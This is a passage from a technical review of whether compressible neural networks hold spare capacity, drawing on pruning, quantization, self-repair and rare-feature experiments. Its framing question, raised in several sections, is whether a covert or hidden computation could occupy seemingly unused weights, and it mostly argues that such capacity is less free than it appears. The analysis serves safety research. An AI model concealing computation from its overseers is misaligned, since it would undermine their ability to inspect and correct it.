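### Compressibility as description length

One theory treats compressibility as a measure of how much a network has learned. It uses the principle of minimum description length, under which the best model is the one that allows the data to be sent in the shortest message. The message contains the model's weights, followed by the data encoded using the model's predictions. Specifying the weights more precisely makes the first part longer but the second part shorter.

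*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extended this principle to neural networks, in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how fast the region of good weight settings around the trained network shrinks as the permitted rise in loss, ε, gets smaller. The region's volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

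Consider a network with two weights, where the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best setting in every direction. The good settings form a disc whose radius is proportional to √ε, so its area is proportional to ε and λ = 1. If the loss doesn't depend on the second weight at all, the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. A weight adds 1/2 to the coefficient if the loss rises with the square of its distance from the best value, and nothing if the loss doesn't depend on it. If the loss rises with the fourth power of that distance, the weight has very little effect near the best value and adds 1/4.

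The length of the message follows from the volume. Picking out a region of volume V from a total volume W takes log(W/V) units of information, which is λ log(1/ε) plus a constant. With n data points, specifying the weights more finely than ε = 1/n is not worth the extra length. The total message then exceeds the shortest possible encoding of the data by

R = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

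where m is a whole number that describes the shape of the region and matters much less than λ. Information theorists call R the redundancy of the code, which has nothing to do with duplicate parts inside a network. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the data adds about λ bits. For a model with a billion weights that all mattered in the ordinary way, λ would be 500 million.

The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights matches the data's true probabilities exactly, and that the data points are independent. Neither assumption is strictly true of language.

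A less formal argument connects λ to quantization. Rounding places the weights on a grid, and the loss stays within the tolerance if the grid cell around the trained weights fits inside the good region. Comparing volumes gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights. Halving λ therefore halves the bits needed. Comparing volumes is a shortcut, though, because a square can have a smaller area than a long thin strip and still stick out at the sides.

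The theory also suggests that more training data will use up flat directions. The total length of the message is about nL + λ log n, where n is the number of data points and L is the loss per data point. Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss 0.001 nats lower than another but a λ that is 1,000 higher. The more complex setting gives the shorter message once 0.001n exceeds 1,000 ln n, at about 17 million data points. This reasoning holds for an idealised statistical learner. It has not been proved for gradient descent, though experimenters have observed the corresponding pattern in small networks.

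### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using copies saved at successive stages of training. For each copy, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats. To estimate the coefficient, they started at the trained weights and took 100 to 200 small random steps, biased towards low loss and towards the starting point. If the loss hardly rises over these steps, the region of good settings is broad and the coefficient is low.

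Over much of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated coefficient. The fits had an R² of at least 0.98, though they left out some checkpoints. Both quantities generally increased during training, so the models became harder to round, as one would expect if training kept putting more of the network to use.

The agreement is less impressive than the R² suggests, because any quantity that grew steadily during training would have given a similar line. In all but the three smallest models, the coefficient rose smoothly with training, and plots of rounding levels against training time looked much the same as plots against the coefficient.

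The estimated coefficients are also far too small to take literally. They were in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of weights, and they changed with the settings of the random walk. With λ = 300 and a tolerance of 0.01 nats, the main term of the theory gives about 2,000 bits for the whole model. Morris and colleagues found that small language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would be millions of bits even for a model with a million weights. The estimates may rank the stages of one training run correctly, but they don't measure how much of a network is free.

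Other compression methods gave weaker support. The amount of factorisation a model could withstand mostly fell as the coefficient rose, but levelled off late in the training of the largest model. Urdshals and colleagues also removed attention heads at random and retrained for 1,000 steps, but did not compare the results with the coefficient because they were too irregular. The connection between the coefficient and compressibility therefore remains untested for pruning, the method closest to the idea of spare neurons.

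### What a flat direction allows

Even a perfect estimate of the coefficient would not settle whether a compressible network has spare capacity for covert computation. Moving the weights along a flat direction in the loss does not harm the network's current performance, but it does not necessarily produce a network that does anything else.

Some neurons output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all of such a neuron's incoming weights, including any constant it adds, and halving all its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same for every input. A layer of 4,000 such neurons therefore has at least 4,000 flat directions of this kind. All of them lower the coefficient, but a second function can't lie along any of them because the network computes the same function everywhere along them.

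Other flat directions change what the network computes, but only on inputs missing from the data used to measure the loss. These changes can be large. LLaMA-3.1-8B, for example, lost programming ability when web pages were used to guide its pruning. Moving along such a direction could in principle add a hidden function, but it could also just damage the network. The coefficient does not distinguish these directions from the harmless rescalings.

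A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero comes closest to the popular picture of spare capacity. Its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the loss, so it could compute almost anything, but no other part of the network receives the result. For the network to use that result, some outgoing weight must become nonzero, and that change is not along the flat direction. Whether the loss then rises depends on what the neuron computes and which inputs activate it, neither of which can be inferred from the flatness of the original direction.

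## Redundancy that helps training and protects against damage

Compression tests are run on a trained, undamaged network. A part that contributes nothing under those conditions may still have helped gradient descent find the solution, or it may take over when another part fails. Either role would explain why a network compresses well without implying that the removable parts were free for other work.

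### Lottery tickets

The best-known evidence that removable weights help training comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by Frankle and Carbin (2019). They trained small image classifiers, removed the smallest weights, and reset the rest to their initial values. They then trained the sparse network by itself, and it could typically match the full network with about a tenth of the weights. When they gave the same connections new random starting values, the sparse network learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. They called the successful subnetwork a winning ticket because a large network contains many subnetworks, and only some happen to start with values that suit the task.

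The commenter in the LessWrong dispute relied on this hypothesis to argue that parts of a large network stay blank. The experiment shows only that a tenth of the weights can learn the task alone, after someone has trained the whole network to find out which tenth. It doesn't show what the other nine tenths were doing when training ended.

### Why a sparse network can get stuck

A small example shows how weights that end up useless can matter at the start of training. A network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and must learn to output the negative of its input, so the product ab must become −1. With half the squared error as the loss, each step changes a in proportion to −b(ab + 1) and b in proportion to −a(ab + 1). If both weights start at 1, they shrink together towards zero, a saddle point where both slopes are zero, and training stalls with an output of zero.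 If the weights start at slightly different values, one of them eventually crosses zero, but progress near the saddle is slow.

If we add a second pair of weights in parallel, starting at 0.1 and −0.1, their product already has the right sign, so this pair grows while the first pair shrinks. Training ends with a product of about −1.01 in the second pair and 0.01 in the first, so an engineer can then delete the first pair with almost no effect. Deleting the second pair before training, when it was the smaller one, would have left the network that stalls.

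The signs of weights matter in larger networks too. In *AC/DC on a Budget*, Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026) studied a training method that alternates between dense phases, in which every weight learns, and sparse phases, in which only the largest weights do. They mainly tested it on an image classifier, with 90% of the weights removed during the sparse phases. When the removed weights came back, many were close to zero but had disproportionately large slopes. Most weights in the final sparse network had reached their final sign by the end of an initial dense period, and most later sign changes also happened in dense phases.

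Nittala and colleagues then replaced the later dense phases with ones that trained only the surviving weights and a small group of removed weights with the largest slopes. This matched the original method's accuracy with a fraction of the computation. So after the initial period, a small, changing selection of the extra weights helped training as much as having all of them at once.

The pattern of connections matters as well. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, pruned small classifiers of handwritten characters in 5,000 steps, retraining after each one. They could remove up to 98% of the connections with little loss of accuracy, but performance collapsed when around 1% remained. A network with the same number of randomly chosen connections could not learn at all. When they shuffled the pruned network's connections but kept the number attached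 to each neuron, it could learn, though not as well as the original network.

These networks come close to the popular picture of a model with vast spare capacity. But many of the removed weights were still contributing to accuracy, which fell rapidly when Pesce and colleagues skipped the retraining.

### Training large and then compressing

Results like these led to the practical advice to train a large network first and compress it afterwards. More recent experiments on language models suggest that this helps, but less than the early work implied.

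In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code with as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. After every training step, they zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix. They still computed gradients for the zeroed weights, so those weights could return later. The models usually started dense and became sparse over the first half of training, which helped substantially. However, some schedules that removed most of the weights within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. A long dense phase may therefore be unnecessary if training can keep changing which weights are nonzero.

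A larger table of mostly zero weights gave better models even when the number of nonzero weights stayed the same. Gao and colleagues explain this by the greater choice of where to put the nonzero weights. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11.4 bits, more than the 8 bits an 8-bit format uses for its value, so the zeros are part of what the network has learned. Pruning shows that certain weights can be zero without harm, but it doesn't show that they could take the other values needed to compute something new.

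Sparse training also gives a rough idea of how widely ordinary networks spread their computation. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, the smallest set of connections that could perform the task was about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting that set from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the remaining connections could not fully replace it.

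The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability. Much of that gap arises because chips are designed for dense tables, and many neurons in the sparse models also stopped working during training, so the gap doesn't measure how much better dense training is at finding solutions. The November review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes sparse training as needing substantially more computing power than ordinary training, and as hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

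A more direct test gives a small network as much data as the large one saw. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed half of the model by various methods, and retrained the rest on another 50 billion tokens. They compared the results with randomly initialised models of the same reduced size, trained on either the last 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, in percent.

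| Parts removed (method) | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron) | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Width of each layer (Minitron) | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Width of each layer (FLAP) | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Single weights (Wanda) | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| Single weights (SparseGPT) | 67.5 | 61.9 | 66.3 |

Pruning gave a large advantage over training small models from scratch, but most of it disappeared once the small models saw all 250 billion tokens. The small model trained from scratch then did better than the model pruned by removing whole layers, but the model pruned by removing single weights kept a lead of about one point. Even this comparison favours pruning in one respect, because the pruned models took about 1.6 times as much training computation, measured as parameters times tokens.

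Liu and colleagues found a similar split in image networks in 2019. In both cases, extra layers or neurons seem to speed up learning without being necessary for the result, while a good pattern of single weights is harder to find without a larger network. The head start also shrinks as pruning becomes more severe, and Xu, Lu and colleagues found that it had nearly vanished when they removed 81% of the model.

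### Are the extra weights free late in training?

If some weights are needed only to find a solution, a defender of the argument from compressibility can reply that those weights are idle once the network has found it, and that a covert computation could use them late in training.

For language models, the best test of this reply varies how long the weights stay in the network. In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 58 million to 468 million parameters and removed between 20% and 80% of the prunable weights during training. The best general schedule used a quarter of the training compute on the full network, half on gradual pruning and the last quarter on the sparse network. The final loss followed a scaling law of the same form as Frantar and colleagues', but with the parameter count averaged over training steps in place of the effective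 parameter count.

In the runs that removed 80% of the weights, the average number of weights over training was about 40% of the starting number. A network cut from 100 million weights to 20 million during training would therefore do as well as one that had 40 million throughout, which is twice its final size. This suggests that the removed weights made a lasting contribution, and it supports the idea that some weights matter mainly for finding the solution.

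But the formula also counts against the reply. A network that kept all 100 million weights throughout training would have an average of 100 million and a lower loss after the same number of tokens. Weights still in the network late in training remain useful because gradient descent continues to adjust them to reduce the loss. In the formula, a weight present for only the last quarter of the steps counts a quarter as much as one present throughout.

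This conclusion holds for large shares of the weights, but a small share could still be spare. The formula's predictions were off by 0.016 nats on average, and removing 1% of the weights for the last quarter of training would almost certainly change the loss by less than that. The formula also can't hold for every schedule, because deleting 80% of the weights at the last step would wreck the model while hardly changing the average weight count. Jin and colleagues fitted the formula to schedules they had tuned to leave enough time for recovery.

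Evidence from a still later stage of training seems to favour the reply. After learning from text, many models go through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems such as mathematics questions. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports experiments that trained only a random selection of the weights in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training between 1% and 0.05% of the weights worked about as well as training them all, but performance collapsed somewhere below 0.01%. In the larger model, 0.05% is 750,000 weights.

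Almost all the weights could therefore stay fixed during this stage, but the model still used them to process every input. The result shows that training can teach a model to solve more problems by changing few weights, which is relevant to how easily gradient descent could add a computation. It doesn't show that the model had any weights it didn't need.

Whether weights become free late in training seems to depend on whether the network still has anything to learn. A handwritten-digit classifier that is already 97% accurate has little use for most of its connections, while a language model midway through training usually has plenty left to learn.

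### Duplicates as protection against noise

Redundant parts can also help after training has found a solution, if something disturbs the network. The simplest case is dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step and scales up the others to compensate.

Suppose K identical units each carry 1/K of a signal s. Dropout switches off each unit with probability q and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − q), so that the average output stays at s. A unit's contribution is then s/(K(1 − q)) with probability 1 − q and zero otherwise, which gives it a variance of s²q/(K²(1 − q)). The units fail independently, so their variances add up to

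expected squared error = s² × q/((1 − q)K)

With q = 0.1, the error is 0.028 times the squared signal for four units, 0.037 for three, 0.056 for two and 0.111 for one.

A compression test runs the network without noise. Under that condition, deleting three of the four units and multiplying the last one's outgoing weight by four leaves the output unchanged, so the test will classify three of them as redundant. Training with dropout penalises each of these deletions. The first raises the squared error by 0.009 of the squared signal, the second by a further 0.019, and the third by a further 0.056. If a covert computation took over one of the units, gradient descent would tend to restore the unit's original function.

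The protection weakens quickly as the number of copies grows. With 100 units, losing one raises the error by only about 0.00001 of the squared signal, so dropout would do very little to preserve the hundredth copy. The argument also assumes that the units fail independently, since duplicates don't help if the same disturbance disables every copy.

A more serious limitation is that developers often train large language models without dropout. Training is still noisy, because each step uses a different random sample of text, which changes the weights, and low-precision arithmetic adds rounding errors. But this noise can be much smaller than the noise from dropout. If rounding gave each unit an independent error of 0.2%, the squared error would be 0.000004/K of the squared signal, nearly 30,000 times less than with dropout at q = 0.1.

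Interference between features in superposition is probably a more important source of noise, and it is why Adler and Shavit's design gives every logical AND a set of neurons. These neurons look like duplicates if one considers only a single AND, but they reduce errors on ordinary inputs, so removing many of them would raise the loss even in a test without artificial noise.

### Prunable units and redundant units

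Experiments on image networks show that removable units come in at least two kinds. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) call a unit prunable if switching it off hardly changes the network's output, and redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activity of other units in the same layer. An engineer can remove a redundant unit by adjusting the outgoing weights of those other units.

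A unit can be prunable or redundant without being both. A unit whose activity is unlike any other's but whose outgoing weights are zero is prunable but not redundant. Two units with identical activity and outgoing weights of 5.5 and −4.5 contribute exactly as much as one unit with a weight of 1, so one of them is redundant. But switching off the first changes their combined contribution from 1 to −4.5 times that activity, so it is not prunable.

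Duplicates like these make the network more fragile. With dropout at q = 0.1, the pair's squared error is about 5.6 times the squared signal, a hundred times that of two copies with weights of 0.5 each. A high count of redundant units is therefore not evidence that a network is well protected against damage.

Casper and colleagues trained networks of different widths and counted their prunable and redundant units. They measured prunability by switching off random units until 20% of the network's answers changed. To measure redundancy, they found the smallest number of independent patterns that could account for 95% of the variation in a layer's activity, and counted the units in excess of that number as redundant. In nearly all their experiments, doubling a network's width more than doubled the number of prunable units, the number of redundant units or both. The number of other units also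 increased, but it less than doubled.

These results support the common belief that wide networks have more units than they need, at least on image tasks where extra width brings little or no gain in accuracy. They don't support the idea that the excess exists mainly for protection. Training with dropout changed the trends only modestly, although dropout is the kind of damage that spare copies would guard against. Changing the spread of the random starting weights had a larger effect, and traded prunable units for redundant ones. Both kinds of unit also appeared in networks that had to memorise random labels. Much of this redundancy may be left over from the starting weights.

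A covert computation could take over a prunable unit directly, but to free a redundant unit, training would first have to move its function elsewhere in the network. In the example with weights of 5.5 and −4.5, any change to only one of the two units would damage the output.

### Self-repair in language models

Language models appear to have built-in protection against damage. When researchers disable one component, others often partly compensate. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023 and observed it even in models trained without dropout.

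The standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Researchers subtract the model's score (logit) for "John" from its score for "Mary". Each increase of 0.5 in this difference multiplies the ratio of Mary's probability to John's by about 1.65.

In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, three attention heads play a large part in producing the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling all three changes the original margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

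A pruning method that tests one component at a time would underestimate both groups. Gong and colleagues also proved that testing single components in the intact network sometimes cannot distinguish a backup from a useless part. For example, suppose a main unit's output p is always 1 in normal operation, and a backup outputs 0.5 − p when that is positive and zero otherwise. The backup outputs zero while the main unit works, but 0.5 when the main unit is disabled and p falls to zero.

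The best method that used only the intact model ranked a backup head above some other head 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Comparing each head's importance before and after removing the main heads raised this to 94%. Anyone looking for spare capacity would have to make similar comparisons before calling a head unused, and guess which main component it might be backing up.

Repair seems to be much weaker in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026), Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues ran the same task on six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. They disabled the heads that retrieve the right name until the lost direct contribution came to 0.5 logits, then measured how much the final margin fell. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network more than made up for the loss, and the margin rose by about 0.05 logits. In the model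 with 12 billion, the margin fell by about 0.38 logits.

They repeated the experiment with larger losses and new sentences. A negative number in the third column means that the margin rose.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed (logits) | Fall in the final margin (logits) | Share of the loss that reached the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | none |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | none |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | none |
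| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% |

Rounding the weights of the retrieval heads to 4 bits gave a similar pattern. Among the Pythia models, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. The results come from one task with template sentences and only one trained model of each size, although a second model family showed the same overall trend. Despite these limits, the results make it risky to assume that larger language models have more backup capacity just because they have more components.

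Much of the repair in the small model also came from attention heads that reduce the score of whatever name the model is about to predict. When the name signal weakens, these heads subtract less, so the score recovers largely without spare parts. In the 410-million-parameter model they normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the margin, and subtracting less made up nearly three quarters of the 0.5-logit loss. In the largest model they normally subtracted only 0.2 logits. Gupta and colleagues suspect that smaller models overshoot in their middle layers and need this correction, but their only evidence is that the overshoot and the correction tend to develop together during training.

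True backups also seem to exist. In GPT-2 XL, disabling ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, and larger contributions from other parts of the network accounted for 0.51. Even in the largest Pythia model, holding the responding heads at their normal output increased the damage by about 0.3 logits.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that repair in general comes from components that were already active. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. One or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect in each model. They turned these neurons' signal down in steps and then reversed it, rather than just disabling the neurons. Most of the components they tested responded linearly, changing a little with every small change in the signal, whereas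 an emergency backup would do nothing until the signal fell below some level and then switch on.

Of 81 candidate components, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of those pushed against the main neurons in the undamaged model. Ahmad and colleagues call these opposing components counterweights, because removing the main signal also removes their opposition. They picked the candidates for their connection with words such as "true" and "false", so the figures don't measure how common counterweights are in general. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task behaved as counterweights.

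This distinction affects how much capacity is free. A counterweight affects the output on ordinary inputs, so changing it generally changes the loss, and gradient descent would tend to counteract a covert computation that disrupted it. If a backup never acts in normal operation, and training includes no dropout or other damage that would bring it into use, the loss does not depend on it and weight decay slowly erases it. A completely dormant backup would therefore be spare capacity for as long as it lasted. But training is unlikely to build one, since it would never lower the loss, and the backups that researchers find in trained models probably contribute to the output on some inputs other than the test sentences.

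## Capacity used only on rare inputs

A head that looks dormant on a few test sentences may be active on other text, and the same is true of any part of a network that handles rare inputs. Suppose a feature helps with one token in a million, and on that token it lowers the loss by 5 nats, which makes the right answer about 150 times as probable. Removing the feature raises the average loss by 0.000005 nats. A compression test with a tolerance of 0.01 nats could therefore miss the removal of 2,000 such features, and the tolerance of 0.5 nats in the Pythia rounding experiments could hide the removal of 100,000.

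A stricter tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because the test text may not contain the token at all. The calibration text in the SparseGPT experiments came to 262,144 tokens. If the rare token turns up independently with a probability of one in a million, the chance that a sample of this size never contains it is e^(−0.262), or about 77%. A model trained on ten trillion tokens would have met it about ten million times. So a feature can be well established in training and still be invisible to the engineer who prunes the model. (Whole layers could play a similar part, as extra steps held in reserve for unusually hard problems.)

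### Images that pruned classifiers get wrong

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) ran the first large study of what compression destroys, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, on image classifiers. They trained 30 networks at each of several levels of pruning, removing the smallest weights gradually during training, and compared them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They counted the images for which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among 30 unpruned ones. They also counted the categories whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall accuracy.

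| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Categories affected | Images whose usual answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by only four percentage points, but it changed the usual answer for about one image in ten.

The smaller numbers in the table are probably noise. Hooker and colleagues called a category affected if the difference was significant at the 5% level, and with 1,000 categories that test gives about 50 false alarms. Rounding the weights to 16 bits changed the accuracy by only 0.03 points but still gave 58 affected categories and 2,019 changed images. So the row for 30% shows little or no effect of pruning, while at 90% about 3,000 more images changed than with rounding.

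Many of these images were hard even for unpruned networks, which got only 40% of them right, compared with 77% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images, including equal numbers for which pruning had and had not changed the answer. Where the answer had changed, 44% of the images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label. Both figures were 9% for the other images. Some of the removed weights evidently helped classify unusual images, and others may only have been fitting mistakes in the data, but both groups were in use.

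### Prune potential

The share of a network that looks removable also depends on how clean the test images are. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) defined a network's prune potential as the largest share of it they could remove, with retraining, without its error rising by more than half a percentage point. They measured this on ordinary images and on images corrupted with noise, blur, fog and similar effects. The table gives the results for removing individual weights, averaged over the corruptions.

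| Network | Prune potential, ordinary images | Prune potential, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG16 needed 2% of its weights to classify ordinary images as well as it did before pruning, but 19%, nearly ten times as many, to do so on corrupted images. Some cases were worse than the averages show. ResNet20's prune potential fell almost to zero under three kinds of noise, and most of the other networks lost much of theirs as the noise increased. The main exception was WRN16-8, an unusually wide and shallow network. Noise hardly affected how far it could be pruned, so it is the network in this group most likely to have spare weights.

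These networks had not seen the corruptions in training, so gradient descent can't have set weights aside for handling them. The extra weights seem to have made the networks more robust as a side effect. Liebenwein and colleagues then added nine of the corruptions to the training images and tested on the rest. ResNet20's prune potential was again about 85% on ordinary images. Its results on corrupted images became much more stable, though its prune potential stayed well below 85% for some corruptions. A small network can therefore represent much of the robustness that pruning destroys, but retraining on clean images does not favor keeping that robustness.

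### Memorised text

Language models give a more direct example of capacity that is used on one kind of text but not on another. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) froze the weights of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and trained an on-off switch for each of its 1,200 attention heads. The training rewarded switching heads off and penalised any rise in the loss on part of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This removed 729 heads. On a separate part of WikiText, the model's perplexity (e raised to the power of its loss) improved from 10.08 to 9.16, a fall in loss of about 0.10 nats.

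They then tested passages from the training data that the model had memorized. Given the first 32 tokens of such a passage, the intact model reproduced the next 32 exactly. The pruned model still did this for 473 of the 5,540 passages, a drop of 91.5%.

As a control, they removed 729 heads at random and repeated this five times. This raised the perplexity to 146.82, an increase in loss of about 2.7 nats, and left 330 passages intact. Recall suffered about as much as it had under the careful selection, so the memorised text was not concentrated in the heads that looked redundant. The careful selection protected the prediction of Wikipedia articles, and if Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro had measured only that, they could have concluded that 61% of the heads were unused.

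The improvement in perplexity is weaker evidence that those heads were harmful in general. The switches were trained on WikiText, so using them to choose heads adapted the model to Wikipedia articles. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro instead tested the model on predicting the last word of a passage of fiction, they could remove only 558 heads, and the two selections differed. Exact recall also exaggerates how much memorized text the model lost, because one wrong token makes the whole passage count as a failure. If errors were independent, a model that got each token right 93% of the time would reproduce 32 in a row only about 10% of the time, so the pruned model may still have retained most of each passage.

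Merullo and colleagues offer an explanation of why average loss fails to reveal memorised material. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. If the curvature is c on a share f of inputs and zero on the rest, the average is f × c. A direction with a curvature of 1,000 on one input in a million has an average curvature of 0.001, so on average it is flatter than a direction with a curvature of 0.01 on every input. Some of the directions that are flat on average, and so make a network compressible, may therefore have very high curvature on a few inputs.

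In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the directions with the lowest average curvature from parts of three layers of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model. Exact recall of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It could still name a country's largest city almost as well as before, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive, one of the least common kinds of fact in the test, fell by 78%.

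Even these directions affected average performance. The edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.04 to 22.84, a 0.18-nat increase in loss and eighteen times the tolerance in the opening example. Thousands of directions may together have a considerable effect even if the effect of each one is too small to measure.

### Rare facts

If compression removes whatever has little effect on average loss, it should remove rare facts before common ones. Most recent evidence supports this, with one apparent exception.

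Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) in seven ways, including pruning, rounding and random noise. They measured how often each fact that the intact model knew survived. For capital cities, survival had a rank correlation of 0.42 with how often the country and its capital appear together in a large public collection of training text (1 would be perfect agreement). For science questions, the correlation with the frequency of the answer was 0.38. As a control, the models looked up codes given in the prompt, which takes no stored knowledge, and the correlation was only 0.08.

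Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, had reported the opposite three months earlier. They tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters under eleven compression methods, on questions about famous and obscure subjects. The compressed models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure subjects than on famous ones. Under methods that remove weights in a fixed pattern, such as two of every four, the share kept on obscure subjects was 23 to 40 percentage points above the overall share. After mild layer removal, one model lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of the others. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

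The two results are compatible if the frequency of the answer matters more than the fame of the subject. An obscure politician is a rare subject, but "politician" is a common answer to a question about someone's occupation, and a damaged model may still give it. Wang and Bagci separated the two effects for capitals. Among countries mentioned equally often, knowledge of the capital survived better when the capital was mentioned more often, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70. The frequency of the country made no consistent difference when capitals were equally common. Damaged models also tended to replace a correct capital with a more common one.

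The facts lost under random damage were largely the ones lost under Wanda pruning, with a correlation of 0.69, although random damage targets no weights in particular. This suggests that Wanda did not simply delete separate weights that each stored one of the lost facts. Rare facts may share their weights with common ones and be easier to disturb. If so, the capacity is even less available for a new computation, which would disturb common facts too.

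Model size seems to make a large difference. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, all eight tested models with fewer than two billion parameters lost the definitions of rare words more often than those of common words when their weights were rounded to about 2.6 bits each. The difference was statistically significant in six of them. Most models above about three billion parameters kept nearly all their definitions. When asked to define "dirge", one of the small models suggested that it was a misspelling of "dire", and in another test it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

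Perplexity predicted this damage poorly. Rounding raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 45% in one model and 48% in another, but the first lost 3.6% of its definitions and the second lost 43.6%.

### Minority languages

Minority languages make up a small part of most training text, so they provide another test. According to *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), removing half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda lowered its accuracy on open questions by 1.1 percentage points in English and by 21.3 points in Swahili. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) rounded the weights of two models with about three billion parameters to 3 bits and found that perplexity rose two to four times as much in other languages as in English.

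Calibration may partly explain both results. As with programming ability, a method that uses English text to decide what to keep will tend to preserve performance in English. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that calibrating on other languages, or on a mixture, can give better-rounded models than calibrating on English alone. The damage can also be easy to repair. Thomas trained a small correction for each language, adding 0.12% to the parameter count, and reversed 70% to 83% of the increase in perplexity for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Compression can therefore badly damage performance in a language even if little of the removed information was specific to that language.

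The damage from compression is also not always uneven. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) reports tests on models in which each token uses only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. The tests compared how removing some experts changed performance in English and in other languages, across 40 combinations of task and model. The other languages did significantly worse than English in nine combinations, but eight of those came from a single task, and part of the gap in that task was built into the task itself. In the remaining tasks, the average difference was no more than 2.7 percentage points on the main accuracy measure.

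### Do rare features survive pruning?

Inside the networks, however, pruning seems to preserve rare features better than frequent ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three small language models before and after pruning. They counted a feature as surviving if the two dictionaries contained closely matching directions for it. With 30% of the weights removed from Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. Rarer features survived at higher rates in at least 15 of 17 conditions.

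Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features share more weights with one another, so pruning is more likely to disrupt them. This is plausible, but their comparison may reflect the dictionaries more than the models. When they trained two dictionaries on the same unpruned model from different random starting values, only 1% to 4% of the features matched. But 50% to 80% matched when they compared dictionaries from an unpruned model and a lightly pruned one. Pruning can't make a model more similar to the original than the original is to itself, so something other than the similarity of the models must have raised the second figure.

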